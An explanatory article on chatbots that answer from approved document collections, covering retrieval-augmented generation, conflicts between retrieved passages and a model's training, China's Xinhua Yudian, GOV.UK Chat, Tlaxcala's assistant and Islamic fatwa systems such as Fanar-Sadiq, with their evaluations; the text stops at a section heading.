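# Chatbots that answer from state-approved sources, and what happens when the model learned something else

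## How a chatbot that answers from approved documents works

Some governments, state media groups and religious authorities run chatbots that should answer only from documents they have approved. A user types a question in ordinary language and receives a written answer, usually with links to the official pages behind it. The answer is written by a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of writing to predict which words come next. The model often comes from a commercial company, which trained it on far more text than the approved documents, so it may have learned things that those documents contradict.

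Some of the best-documented examples are ordinary public services. Portugal opened an assistant on its gov.pt portal in January 2025. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports that it searches the portal's own pages on more than 2,300 services. Britain's GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, opened to signed-in users of the government's app in May 2026, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). The United States launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. According to its web page, quoted in Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, it answers "only from official government sources".

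The standard design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a name introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The operator chooses a fixed set of approved documents. For each question, a search step called retrieval picks out passages that seem relevant, and software adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Grounding means basing the answer on those passages instead of on what the model learned in training.

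### One question, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a country's statistics office publishes a bulletin that puts unemployment at 3%. The language model behind the government's chatbot learned a figure of 8% in training, from foreign newspapers and independent economists. A citizen asks the chatbot for the unemployment rate.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each approved document into passages, often called chunks, because a whole bulletin covers too many subjects to match well against one question. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million blocks of 100 words. GOV.UK Chat cuts each page along its headings, so that a passage keeps its place in the argument. According to the Government Digital Service's official description, *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), the site has over 700,000 pages. A filter removes those likely to contain personal data or otherwise unsuitable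 for a chatbot, and the remaining 100,000 or so yield roughly 700,000 passages. Splitting is optional. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes a system for the Mexican state of Tlaxcala that stores each of 1,143 administrative procedures as one undivided record, which keeps a fee with the procedure it belongs to.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vector for the sentence with the 3% figure is close to those for other sentences about jobs and unemployment. These vectors form the index.

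When a question arrives, a router may first decide whether and where to search. In GOV.UK Chat, the language model itself does this, separating greetings and requests for advice from questions that official guidance can answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). If the question goes through, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the search compares that vector with the ones in the index. Lewis and colleagues scored each passage by the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The few passages with the highest scores go on to the next step. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in their training runs.

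Operators adjust this ranking. The Tlaxcala system combines the vector search with a keyword search and uses another model to rescore the best candidates. GOV.UK Chat weights documents by type so that current and relevant pages rank higher. Its designers set the weights after reviewing every document type on the site. The weights are an editorial decision, because they help determine whether the model receives the bulletin or an older audit report when both mention unemployment.

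The software then combines the question, the selected passages and an instruction to use nothing else into a prompt, the text that the model receives. GOV.UK Chat also asks the model to ignore its training data. Outsiders cannot check the wording of that request. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* explains that the team published the program's code but kept the prompts private because its tests had shown that they would help anyone trying to make the system misbehave.

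The model then writes its answer. In the hypothetical example, the citizen should see that unemployment is 3%, with a link to the bulletin. Some operators check the draft before releasing it. GOV.UK Chat uses another model to check the draft's tone and quality and to look for stray advice. The Tlaxcala system checks that every fee in the draft appears in the retrieved record.

### The formula

In symbols, the chatbot produces an answer y with probability

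p(y | q, R(q, D))

where q is the question, D the approved collection and R the search step. The vertical bar means "given", and R(q, D) stands for the handful of passages that the search picks out of D for this question. Lewis and colleagues used a longer version, because one of their models drew up an answer from each passage z separately and weighted the results by the search score:

p(y | q) ≈ Σ p(z | q) · p(y | q, z), summed over the top passages z

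GOV.UK Chat can use several pages for one answer. The short form is enough for a system that puts its passages into one prompt.

The operator exerts control through D. The search can return only what the collection contains, so the newspaper article with the 8% figure never reaches the prompt. But p also depends on the model's parameters, which the operator has not approved. These are the numbers, fixed by training, that turn any prompt into a probability for each possible answer. An instruction to ignore the training data only adds text to the right of the bar. It can shift the probabilities, but it cannot remove the parameters, and without them the model could not process the bulletin.

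Lewis and colleagues found that their system could draw on both retrieved documents and its training within a single sentence. They asked it for a quiz clue about Hemingway and tracked how much each retrieved passage influenced each word. A passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had a strong influence when the model began the title. That influence faded after the first word, and the model finished the title from what it had learned in training. The same generator completed the title when given only the words "The Sun" and no documents. A correct citation therefore doesn't prove that every word of an answer came from the cited page.

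### Changing the collection

Replacing D changes the answers without changing the model. Lewis and colleagues tested this with two indexes of Wikipedia, one from December 2016 and one from December 2018, and a list of 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between those dates. They asked the same model the same template question about each post, once with each index.

| Index in use | Correct on 2016 leaders | Correct on 2018 leaders |
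| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The swap shows that the document collection can determine the answer. It doesn't show how reliably this happens in a present-day chatbot, because the researchers had fine-tuned their small generator (400 million parameters) to answer from retrieved passages. GOV.UK Chat uses a general-purpose model without fine-tuning it and relies on instructions instead.

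Operators use this property every day. The British publishing system sends each new or updated page to the chatbot's index. HM Treasury's *HERMeS* describes an internal tool that updates its search index when documents are added to or deleted from a folder. FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* reports that Joe Gebbia, the US Chief Design Officer, said changes to government websites would reach America.gov immediately. He also called the chatbot "trained" on one official source of truth, but immediate updates fit a search index much better than training. If the invented statistics office revises its bulletin from 3% to 4%, the chatbot can give the new figure as soon as the index is updated.

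Adding documents to the collection can affect what the chatbot retrieves as much as deleting them. Cruz Degante took 130 test questions whose answers were in the Tlaxcala catalogue and added 924 telephone-directory entries to the same index. Although every procedure was still in the collection, the right one came first for 111 questions, down from 119, because short directory entries that shared an agency's acronym ranked above it.

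The alternative to retrieving documents is to train the model further. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) gives the usual objection, that knowledge held in a model's parameters is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) points out that continued training can also make a model forget other things. Retrieval is cheaper, but the same survey notes that it leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model keeps what it learned before and conflicts with the documents become inevitable.

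Grounding changes the model's input without changing its parameters. Retraining changes the parameters, for instance to align a model with approved values such as the corpus of Chinese value rules compiled in *CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), and it affects answers even when the prompt contains no documents. A topic filter, or refusal rule, blocks an answer whatever the documents contain. Such a rule may explain why America.gov answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election one day and declined it the next, as The Straits Times reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*.

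### Agreement, conflict and no document

Suppose the statistics office withdraws its bulletin and the search finds no replacement. R(q, D) is then empty, and the expression reduces to p(y | q), which depends only on the question. The model answers from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can state without any document. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) identifies this knowledge by asking the model the question in isolation and recording its answer, which counts as parametric knowledge even if it is wrong. In the invented case, the answer is 8%.

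A plain nearest-match search seldom comes back empty, because it returns the closest passages even when they are barely related to the question. An operator can set a minimum score and have the system abstain (decline to answer because the passages don't support an answer) when no passage reaches it. The Tlaxcala system does this, and asks the citizen to choose when several procedures fit about equally well. Without such a rule, the model can answer from what it learned in training. On a standard test set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, though some of those correct answers may have come from indirect clues in the passages rather than from recall alone.

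The invented question can therefore meet three situations. For the case of agreement, assume that the model had learned 3% as well.

| Situation | Figure in the retrieved passage | Figure the model learned | Possible answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Conflict | 3% | 8% | 3%, 8%, or a mixture |
| No document | none | 8% | 8%, or abstention |

If an outside tester asks only questions on which the approved documents match what the model learned in training, they cannot find out whether the documents have any influence. The chatbot gives 3% and cites the bulletin, but it would have given 3% without it.

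Xu and colleagues use the term context-memory conflict for cases where a retrieved passage contradicts what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge). Bae and colleagues sort the responses into those that match the learned answer, those that match the passage, and everything else. Giving the passage's answer is called context-following, and how often it happens varies widely with the model and the question.

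Xu and colleagues trace these conflicts mainly to outdated training data and false information in the documents. In the invented case, unemployment may have been 8% when the model's training ended and fallen since, or the bulletin may be false. The economists may also have counted people who had given up looking for work while the statistics office did not, in which case both figures are right by their own definitions. The formula is the same in all of these cases and has no term for whether a figure is true.

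Approved documents can also contradict one another. If the search returns the bulletin with 3% and a central bank report with 5%, the model faces an inter-context conflict, a contradiction between two retrieved passages. It needs no political dispute to arise: last year's bulletin next to this year's is enough. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on a set of 5,781 such cases, and found that they still resolved them poorly and leaned towards whichever evidence came earlier. The order in which the search step lists its passages may thus tip the answer. (Xu and colleagues add a category for contradictions within the model's own memory, which surface when the same question, worded differently, draws different answers; *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) keeps the same division.)

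### Accuracy and conformity

Operators who have a chatbot answer from approved documents want accuracy (fewer invented answers), conformity (only sanctioned answers), or both.

Tlaxcala's system is a clear example of a chatbot built for accuracy. Mexican law makes officials liable for misinforming citizens about fees, and Cruz Degante designed the system to avoid inventing them. It handles 89% of its traffic with fixed templates instead of text the model writes freely. Two analysts audited 40 freely written answers and found no invented amounts, though a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.81%. Because Cruz Degante was evaluating his own system, he gave the audit to analysts who had not helped develop it.

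The two aims coincide for fees, because the state sets the fee and the official record settles what it is. An unemployment rate is different, because the statistics office can only measure it, and the true rate is the same whatever the bulletin contains. If the true rate in the invented country is 3%, a chatbot that answers 3% is accurate and conforms to the bulletin. If the true rate is 8%, the same answer with the same citation still conforms but is wrong, and a chatbot that gives the learned figure of 8% is right but has failed its operator. A check like Tlaxcala's, applied to the unemployment rate, would pass 3% and flag 8% in either case.

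The usual quality scores can also miss errors in the approved documents. The Government Digital Service lists groundedness, meaning that answers strictly follow the retrieved content, separately from factual accuracy. But it also checks the facts against GOV.UK, so an error on an official page would pass both tests. This is sensible for passport applications, because the government's page is the best authority. For a contested statistic, a high score would show that the chatbot repeats the approved documents faithfully, but its accuracy would depend entirely on who wrote them and how honestly.

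## Government and party collections: what is in them and who decides

A news archive describes events that its publisher did not decide, unlike Tlaxcala's catalogue, which lists fees the publisher sets. When a ruling party controls the archive's publisher, the party has an interest in how those events are described.

### Xinhua Yudian

On 26 June 2026, China's official news agency, Xinhua, launched Xinhua Yudian (roughly "Xinhua lexicon"), a chatbot built on such an archive. According to Xinhua (2026), it combines the agency's own data with "cutting-edge large-model technologies" and can answer questions about the news, trace sources, check information and draft articles. Xinhua leads the project, and its Shanghai-listed subsidiary, Xinhuanet, develops and runs the software.

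Xinhuanet set out the plan for investors in a feasibility report on 5 June. UDN's *AI浪潮下滿足中共黨政機關需求 新華網斥資52億打造「新華語典」*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the budget as 1.12 billion yuan (roughly $165 million). Xinhuanet has redirected 741 million yuan that it had raised by selling shares, and the rest comes from its own funds. It expects to recover the investment in a little over four years, helped by the more than 20,000 government users it already serves.

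The project therefore has to make money, but it also has a political purpose. Reuters quotes the filings as describing an agent for "learning, researching, and disseminating" Xi Jinping Thought, the official ideology named after China's leader. *推廣習思想 中國研發AI工具* (張, 2026) quotes the project papers as stating that the agent "bears the Party's surname" and that the Party controls it. The papers list its intended users as staff of party and government bodies, research institutes, universities and state firms. At the launch, Xinhua's president, Fu Hua, promised to respect the limits of "ideological security", according to *新华社权威AI时政资讯智能体“新华语典”正式上线* (董, 2026).

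### What the archive holds

The filings call the collection "pure and clean". Xinhuanet's *新华语典，重磅发布！* (2026) describes it as 95 years of the agency's data, updated as Xinhua releases new material. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *主动拥抱人工智能时代的积极尝试* (2026) puts its size at several hundred billion characters, sorted by more than 1,000 subject tags on four levels.

Three hundred billion characters is a surprising amount of text for one news agency. Over the 95 years since 1931, it averages about 8.7 million characters a day, or more than 8,000 articles of 1,000 characters each. In its early years, according to the same article, the agency worked by radio from horseback and from cave dwellings. So a good part of the collection probably comes from elsewhere, unless the count includes translations and duplicates. The project papers mention "trusted sources" alongside Xinhua's own, which could include outside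 material. Without a list of those sources, outsiders can't tell whether the collection includes a foreign news agency or only other Chinese state media.

The collection's size also limits what "approved" can mean. Someone who reads 500 characters a minute would need about 5,000 working years to read 300 billion. Xinhua's editors presumably approved each of the agency's own dispatches before publishing it, but nobody could have reread them all for the chatbot. For most of the collection, approval must depend on who published a text, perhaps with automatic filters as well.

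Old dispatches can contradict newer ones because the party line has changed. Chinese state media praised the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and the Party formally condemned it in 1981. If the index contains both positions, a question about those years can retrieve two contradictory official passages (an inter-context conflict). The operator can prevent this by leaving out older texts or ranking them lower, and the subject tags might help with that. Xinhuanet's launch announcement explains how new texts are added to the collection but not how old ones are removed. The same problem arises when a minister falls from favour, because the flattering profiles stay in the index until somebody removes them.

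"Answers only from approved documents" may be a fair description of the chat function, but the wider product also draws on other material. Its daily briefings combine items that senior editors have screened with items that AI selects from the whole web, according to Xinhuanet. The company also offers to monitor online opinion for clients, which it could hardly do from Xinhua's archive alone. An institution can also have its own knowledge base of internal papers, installed on its premises, and the institution decides what goes in.

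Some of the chatbot's own writing may end up in the collection. In May 2026 Xinhua Daily Telegraph began a column of commentaries that people write together with Xinhua Yudian. The first was about a mining disaster in Shanxi province, according to UDN. Xinhua Daily Telegraph reports that a screen at the launch event showed a finished press release about the event within seconds of its end. If Xinhua publishes such texts and the index includes everything it publishes, the chatbot could later retrieve a passage it helped write and cite it as an authoritative source. The citation would be correct but would add no independent evidence.

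### Checking quotations and checking facts

A closed collection is very well suited to checking quotations. Officials drafting documents can use Xinhua Yudian to check that they have quoted Xi correctly. They paste in a text or photograph a page, and the software looks for the original passage and points out errors. UDN's *確保「準確無誤」引用…中國斥資11億開發新AI推習思想* calls this a tool for checking politically sensitive quotations.

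Here accuracy and conformity are nearly the same thing, as they are for Tlaxcala's fees, because the task is to check wording against a published text that Xinhua has. Once the search has found the right passage, an ordinary program can compare it word by word with the wording being checked, so the language model's training need not affect the result.

Xinhua Yudian also offers to tell users whether a piece of news is true, which is much harder to do from an archive. Suppose residents of a mining town report more deaths than the authorities have announced. If the collection contains only the official toll, the chatbot can correctly report that its sources do not support the residents' figure. That doesn't show the figure is wrong, because the collection could not have included the residents' evidence. A careful system would answer that it can't confirm the claim, but one that treats missing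 support as disproof would call the claim false and show a link to an official source next to the verdict.

There is little evidence of how well any of this works. Xinhua Daily Telegraph promises a tool that finds errors and makes none of its own, and Xinhuanet quotes guests at the launch who had tried the chatbot and praised it. Neither gives an error rate. The foreign criticism that UDN collects is about the project's purpose rather than its accuracy. Deutsche Welle reported fears of a revived personality cult, and the website Modern Diplomacy described AI as becoming a means of strengthening ideology.

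### Retrieval or training?

Reports often say that party chatbots are "trained on" approved texts. This may be literally true, or it may be a loose way of describing a search index, as was probably the case with America.gov.

Xinhua Yudian appears to use retrieval, probably with some training as well. It needs a searchable archive to trace quotations to their sources and to keep up with the news. But Fu also spoke of continuous model training together with users, and VietnamPlus' *Hãng thông tấn Tân Hoa xã ra mắt từ điển Trí tuệ* describes the archive as clean ground for training specialised models. Press reports can further blur the distinction between retrieval and training. Reuters wrote that the agent would be "built on" Xinhua's corpus, but The Insider's *Агенство «Синьхуа» вложит больше 1 млрд юаней в ИИ-агента для пропаганды идей*, citing Reuters, described the corpus as one for training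 the AI.

It is also unclear whether an older Chinese system was trained on its collection of texts or retrieves answers from it. In May 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, presented a language model and chatbot from its research institute. The Insider reports that the developers trained it on Xi's writings, while other accounts describe a chatbot that answers from a knowledge base. Officials said at the time that the expertise and authority of the corpus ensured the professional quality of the answers. That fits both accounts, because "corpus" can mean training text or a searchable collection.

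A tester with access to the system could tell whether the official wording comes from the document collection or from the model itself by disconnecting the collection, asking the same questions and checking whether the wording still appears. An outsider who can only type questions has a weaker test, which is to ask about a correction within an hour of the agency publishing it. An answer that reflects the correction suggests the chatbot retrieved it, but an unchanged answer proves little because the search may have missed the new page.

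### Who admits the documents

The four systems in the table below all rely on official texts, but they differ in how those texts are added and in the evidence about how the systems work.

| System | What the collection holds | How documents get in | Intended users | Evidence on the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xinhua Yudian | Xinhua's archive and unnamed "trusted sources" | Xinhua's releases enter as they appear; institutions can add their own papers to separate knowledge bases | Mainly staff of party and state bodies, universities and state firms | Operator's claims, which suggest retrieval and perhaps training |
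| China's 2024 cyberspace model | Xi's writings, among other texts | Not documented | Not documented | Conflicting reports |
| GOV.UK Chat | About 100,000 pages of the government's website | Official pages enter after a filter for unsuitable material | Signed-in users of the government's app | Published design and code: retrieval |
| Tlaxcala's assistant | 1,143 administrative procedures | The state's own catalogue | Citizens | Published design and tests: retrieval |

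The British and Mexican developers have explained their systems in enough detail for others to criticise them. Anyone can read the GOV.UK pages that GOV.UK Chat relies on and compare them with an answer. But a government still decides what the collection contains, as in China.

The chatbot on Malaysia's MyGOV service went out of operation in August 2025. Such details are missing for it, so it isn't known whether its faults came from the documents, the search or the model. Malaysian journalists have objected to AIFA, their government's fact-checking assistant. Any such assistant makes a government the judge of claims about itself, however well the software works.

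Private and public-service publishers also run closed collections. European public broadcasters have a news chatbot called Neo, and the Philippine news site Rappler has one called Rai. Both exclude most of the web. A publisher may do this simply because it wants to take responsibility only for journalism whose origin it knows, so a closed collection is not in itself a sign of political control.

It matters more who can keep a document out. An independent newsroom can publish a report that embarrasses the government, and the report can then enter its chatbot's collection, though the newsroom can have blind spots, especially about its owners or its own mistakes. The Party controls both Xinhua and its agent, so a critic's report enters the collection only if a Party-controlled organisation lets it in. Government websites fall in between. They sometimes carry critical findings by auditors or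 independent reviewers, but a government department rarely publishes its opponents' case against it.

Users' access to other sources also matters. A British user who doubts an answer about a benefit can read a newspaper or ask a charity, and a Rappler reader can turn to a rival site. China blocks many foreign news sites, so its citizens have fewer ways to find out what an official collection omits. The lack of alternatives makes little difference to an official who only wants Xi's exact words, but it can determine what someone believes about how many miners died.

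### When the official page is out of date

A collection can also mislead people unintentionally. If a passport office raises its fee on 1 March but doesn't update its web page until 1 April, a chatbot that follows the page will give the old fee throughout March and link to the official source. An applicant who trusts it will bring too little money, even though the search found the right page and the model copied it correctly.

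Two delays contribute to such errors: the time between the new rule and the new page, and the time between the new page and the updated index. Operators can nearly eliminate the indexing delay with software, and the immediate updates promised for America.gov and Xinhua Yudian address that delay. How soon the page changes depends on whether the office that changes the rule also remembers to update the page.

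The instruction to ignore training data usually helps, since official pages change after a model's training has ended. But it can make an answer worse if a page is outdated and a newer model has learned the correct fee from a news report, because the model is instructed to use the page anyway. The chatbot can't determine from the fees alone which is newer. An operator can store the date each page was last reviewed and show it next to the answer, or have the system warn users when a page about fees hasn't been reviewed for a long time. If two pages list different fees, the system can also tell the user about the discrepancy instead of silently choosing one.

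## Religious rulings as the source of answers

A fatwa is an answer to a question of Islamic law from a qualified scholar (a mufti) or an official body. Two fatwas can contradict each other and both be valid. Sunni Muslims, for example, follow four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which differ on many points. If two government pages list different passport fees, correcting or updating them resolves the conflict, but a chatbot that answers from fatwas has to deal with disagreements that no update will remove.

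Dubai's Islamic affairs department opened an automated service called Virtual Ifta in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, though it is unclear whether it still runs in that form. One of the best-documented systems today is the Qatar Computing Research Institute's Fanar-Sadiq. It answers in Arabic and English, runs on Qatar's own Fanar language model, and was used about 1.9 million times in less than a year, as Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues report in *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026).

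### Why one search isn't enough

Abbas and colleagues do not rely on retrieval-augmented generation alone because it fails in predictable ways on religious questions. The model may misquote a verse, make a legal claim with a weak source or none, or get the arithmetic wrong when dividing an estate. They therefore built separate tools for different kinds of questions and a router to choose between them.

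A small classifier first sorts questions by whether they concern Islam, sending those that do to the religious system and the rest to general-purpose assistants. On a test set of 1,716 questions, it recognised 92.4% of the Islamic ones. At that rate, about one in thirteen Islamic questions would go to an assistant that wasn't built to answer them.

The router then sorts the remaining questions into nine types. The shares below come from 705 real user questions that the researchers used to test it.

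| Type of question | Share of test questions | How the system answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rulings on what is allowed or required | 31.4% | Searches more than 50,000 religious and legal texts, then writes an answer with citations |
| General knowledge of Islam | 29.1% | Searches a wider collection, then writes an answer |
| Dividing an inheritance | 17.4% | Applies fixed rules in a calculator |
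| Zakat (obligatory almsgiving) | 5.3% | Applies fixed rules in a calculator |
| The Quran | 4.7% | Looks up or counts verses in a database, or searches for material on their meaning |
| Supplications (set prayers for an occasion) | 3.9% | Copies the stored text |
| Islamic calendar | 3.6% | Converts dates by rule |
| Prayer times and direction | 2.4% | Calculates them from the user's location |
| Greetings | 2.1% | Writes a short reply |

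A language model sorts each question by type, returning a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.5 or the output is garbled, the software compares the question's vector with those of stored example questions and picks the closest type.

The router chose the same type as the human annotators for 90.1% of the questions. GPT-5 and Gemini matched the annotators on 89.3% and 89.7% without special preparation, at most about six questions fewer. The real error rate may be higher than 10%, because the researchers discarded questions on which the annotators had no majority, and those are probably the hardest to classify. A mistake can matter a lot, because if the router classifies an inheritance question as a general legal one, the user gets a freely written answer instead of a calculation.

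### Looking up, calculating and writing

When a user asks for verse 255 of the second chapter of the Quran, the software works out the reference, fetches the verse from a database and returns it exactly as stored, so the language model cannot paraphrase it. For a counting question, such as "How many verses are in the last thirtieth of the Quran?", a small model turns the question into a database query, which in this case returns 564. In tests on questions from real users, this model got all 62 requests for verses and 70 of the 74 counting questions right. Only questions about what a verse means go through the usual process of retrieving documents and writing an answer.

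The inheritance calculator shows why free writing is a poor fit for some questions. Suppose a man dies and leaves a wife, two daughters and both parents. Under the Quranic rules that the calculator uses, the wife's share is 1/8, the daughters' together 2/3, and each parent's 1/6. These add up to more than the whole estate:

1/8 + 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 27/24

Islamic law solves this by reducing every share in proportion, a step called *'awl*. The wife's 1/8 becomes 1/9, so she receives $30,000 from an estate of $270,000. The daughters receive $80,000 each and the parents $40,000 each. The calculator applies this rule the same way every time, but someone still has to name the right heirs, and the software has to extract them correctly from the question.

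Abbas and colleagues compared the calculator's results with published inheritance fatwas from IslamWeb, a Qatari website, so the test measures agreement with that site's muftis. GPT-5 judged that 802 of 883 cases (91%) matched. In a second run, which extracted and judged the cases differently, 747 of 884 (84.5%) matched. Since the score depends this much on the setup, some mismatches probably come from misread fatwas and not from the calculator.

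For a question about what is allowed, the system retrieves up to 12 documents by default. The model is instructed to state what the ruling covers and assumes, and to keep the ruling separate from the evidence. Its instructions rank the Quran first, then authenticated hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did), then scholarly consensus, then analogy. The model tags each piece of evidence with a number. After the model finishes its answer, the software collects the tags and links each one to its source document. If the answer depends on the exact wording of a verse, the model can retrieve the stored text.

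Matching citation tags to the retrieved documents can expose a citation to something the search never returned, but a sentence saying something is permitted could still have a valid link to a fatwa that forbids it. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that citations may be incomplete and plan to check hadith quotations more rigorously.

### How well it does

The researchers tested the whole system on five sets of questions. PalmX, QIAS and IslamTrust are multiple-choice tests. The other two require a written answer, which GPT-4.1 compared with a reference answer.

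| Test set | Subject | Questions | Fanar alone | Fanar-Sadiq | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PalmX | Islamic culture | 1,000 | 72.5% | 85.5% | 84.4% |
| QIAS | Inheritance | 1,000 | 63.5% | 72.2% | 94.5% |
| IslamTrust | Ethics | 406 | 83.2% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| IslamicFaithQA | Short factual answers | 3,810 | 48.2% | 65.4% | 56.6% |
| FatwaQA | Law and finance | 2,000 | 44.5% | 65.1% | 67.0% |

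The comparison with Fanar alone is the most useful, because the two systems share a language model. The added tools and documents raised the score on every test, by 9 to 21 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro still had a higher average without these additions, 79.6% against 76.5%.

The inheritance result is surprising because a calculator should help most with those questions. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the system works out the right shares and then picks the wrong option from the list. They may be right, but the overall score doesn't show whether an error happened this way or because the router sent the question to the wrong tool.

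About a third of the answers on FatwaQA did not match the reference answer. Some of them may have been defensible, because a grader with only one reference answer can mark a valid ruling from another school of Islamic law as wrong.

### How a collection chooses a school

Muslim jurists disagree about whether a traveller who has water, but would miss the time for prayer if he washed with it, may use dry ablution (wiping his face and hands with clean earth) and pray on time. *Using AI for Islamic Jurisprudence Questions* (Shahzad, Ashraf and Salama, 2026) traces the disagreement. The Hanbali and Shafi'i schools don't allow it, and neither do the main Hanafi and Maliki positions. But the Maliki scholar al-Hattab recorded an opinion within his school that does, and noted that Zufar, an early Hanafi, agreed.

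Suppose one operator fills its collection with Shafi'i manuals, and another uses a small library of Maliki books that includes al-Hattab's. The first chatbot tells the traveller to wash, and the second tells him to use earth. Both cite a genuine text, and both may leave out that other scholars disagree. The operators may simply have used the books they had in digital form, without deciding which opinion to favour.

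Religious authorities also disagree on modern questions such as yoga. In *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Jana (2026) collected fourteen published rulings on yoga and counted eight that forbid it and six that allow it as pure exercise. Singapore's Islamic council permits yoga for health if the chants and spiritual symbols are removed, while a fatwa institute in Zambia forbids it because it traces even the postures to idol worship. A chatbot built on either body's rulings would give a clear, well-sourced answer, but the two answers would conflict.

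Putting everything into one collection doesn't solve the problem, because the search may then return both rulings. The outcome of this inter-context conflict may depend on their order.

Fanar-Sadiq's tools handle disagreement in different ways. The inheritance calculator, which covers only Sunni law, shows the results side by side when the schools differ, for example the Hanafi division and the majority one. The zakat calculator applies only one view. Zakat on savings is 2.5% a year, but only for people whose wealth reaches a minimum, which scholars set at the value of either 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver. The calculator uses whichever is lower, because that makes more people pay and so benefits the poor.

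If gold cost $100 a gram and silver $1, the gold threshold would be $8,500 and the silver threshold $595. Someone with $5,000 in savings would owe $125 according to Fanar-Sadiq and nothing under the gold threshold. Here the choice of threshold is in the program's code, so replacing the documents would not change it.

### Personal cases and new questions

A mufti usually answers one person. Jana describes a fatwa as the result of applying the law's sources to a particular situation, including the asker's circumstances. A searchable archive keeps the answer but may leave out much of the situation.

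For example, scholars from several schools hold that a divorce declared in anger doesn't count if the husband had completely lost control of himself. If a man who was merely irritated asks a chatbot whether his divorce counts, his question looks a lot like the one in the archive, so the search may retrieve a ruling meant for a man who had lost control. A mufti could ask him how angry he was. Fanar-Sadiq's model has to state its assumptions, which helps if the man notices that they don't fit him.

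Splitting a fatwa into passages can also separate the ruling from its conditions. Nebras, a system from An-Najah National University in the West Bank, can search short passages and then retrieve the whole fatwa containing a match, as Al-Huwari explains in *NEBRAS* (2025).

Some questions have no ruling yet. Muftis can extend the law to them, often by analogy with a settled case, but a chatbot confined to existing rulings has no answer to give. In these cases, Nebras gives a fixed reply saying that it lacks the information. Fanar-Sadiq's instructions list analogy among the accepted sources, which seems to allow the model to draw its own analogy. That would amount to a new ruling that no scholar had approved.

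Jana found that GPT-4o did something similar when asked what particular scholars and institutions had ruled on yoga. In three cases it reported no specific ruling and inferred that the scholar or institution would probably allow yoga, although all three had published rulings that forbid it.

GPT-4o gave the correct position in six of the fourteen cases, and Jana classes all eight errors as too permissive. In some of these errors, the model linked to the right source but reported the opposite of what it contained. At least one of the eight is debatable. Jana summarizes IslamWeb's ruling as saying that a modified form of yoga may be permissible but isn't recommended, yet GPT-4o was marked wrong for answering that modified yoga is allowed.

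### What scholars made of the answers

Religious scholars have assessed document-based systems in at least two studies, both very small.

Shahzad and colleagues built FatawaRAG, which pairs a small open model, Llama 3 8B, with rulings from a Canadian fatwa centre. They asked it and ChatGPT three questions, on Islamic home finance, dry ablution and divorce in anger. Two Canadian scholars rated the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, faithfulness and clarity. FatawaRAG averaged 4.8 over the nine scores, and ChatGPT averaged 3.2.

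ChatGPT made real mistakes, including one on home finance. Shahzad and colleagues asked it whether a bank that buys a house and resells it to a customer at a markup may keep the title until the last instalment. ChatGPT answered that this resembles a forbidden interest-bearing loan, but they report that the industry's own Islamic standards allow it.

But the scoring favoured FatawaRAG. The researchers defined accuracy as being legally correct according to the collection, which only FatawaRAG could search, so the scores measured conformity as much as accuracy. On dry ablution, ChatGPT gave the minority view that al-Hattab recorded and got 4 for accuracy, while FatawaRAG gave the majority view and got 5. The study used only three questions, too few to establish how often either system is right.

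Al-Huwari used ten questions from An-Najah University's fatwa website and had the Palestinian Dar al-Ifta, the official fatwa authority, decide which answers to accept.

| Model | Documents supplied | Answers accepted, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 6 |
| GPT-4o | None | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | The correct fatwa and a related one | 8 |

The rise from three to eight is large even for only ten questions, and it came from Llama, the model that had done worst without documents. But Al-Huwari gave Llama the correct fatwa by hand, so the result shows how much documents help once the search has found the right one. Even with the correct fatwa, Llama gave two answers that the authority rejected.

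The full Nebras system, which had to find the documents itself, got nine answers accepted. That isn't meaningfully better than eight, and Al-Huwari reached it after comparing several search methods and settings. It is also unclear who judged the answers. The thesis attributes the evaluation to "a human expert", while in the acknowledgements Al-Huwari thanks the Palestinian Dar al-Ifta for assessing the system's fatwas.

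A larger test on 100 questions used only automatic scores, which measure how closely an answer resembles the mufti's in wording or meaning. Nebras scored about the same as GPT-4o. These scores are a weak guide to whether a ruling is right, since "this is permitted" and "this is not permitted" differ by only one word.

### Who may answer

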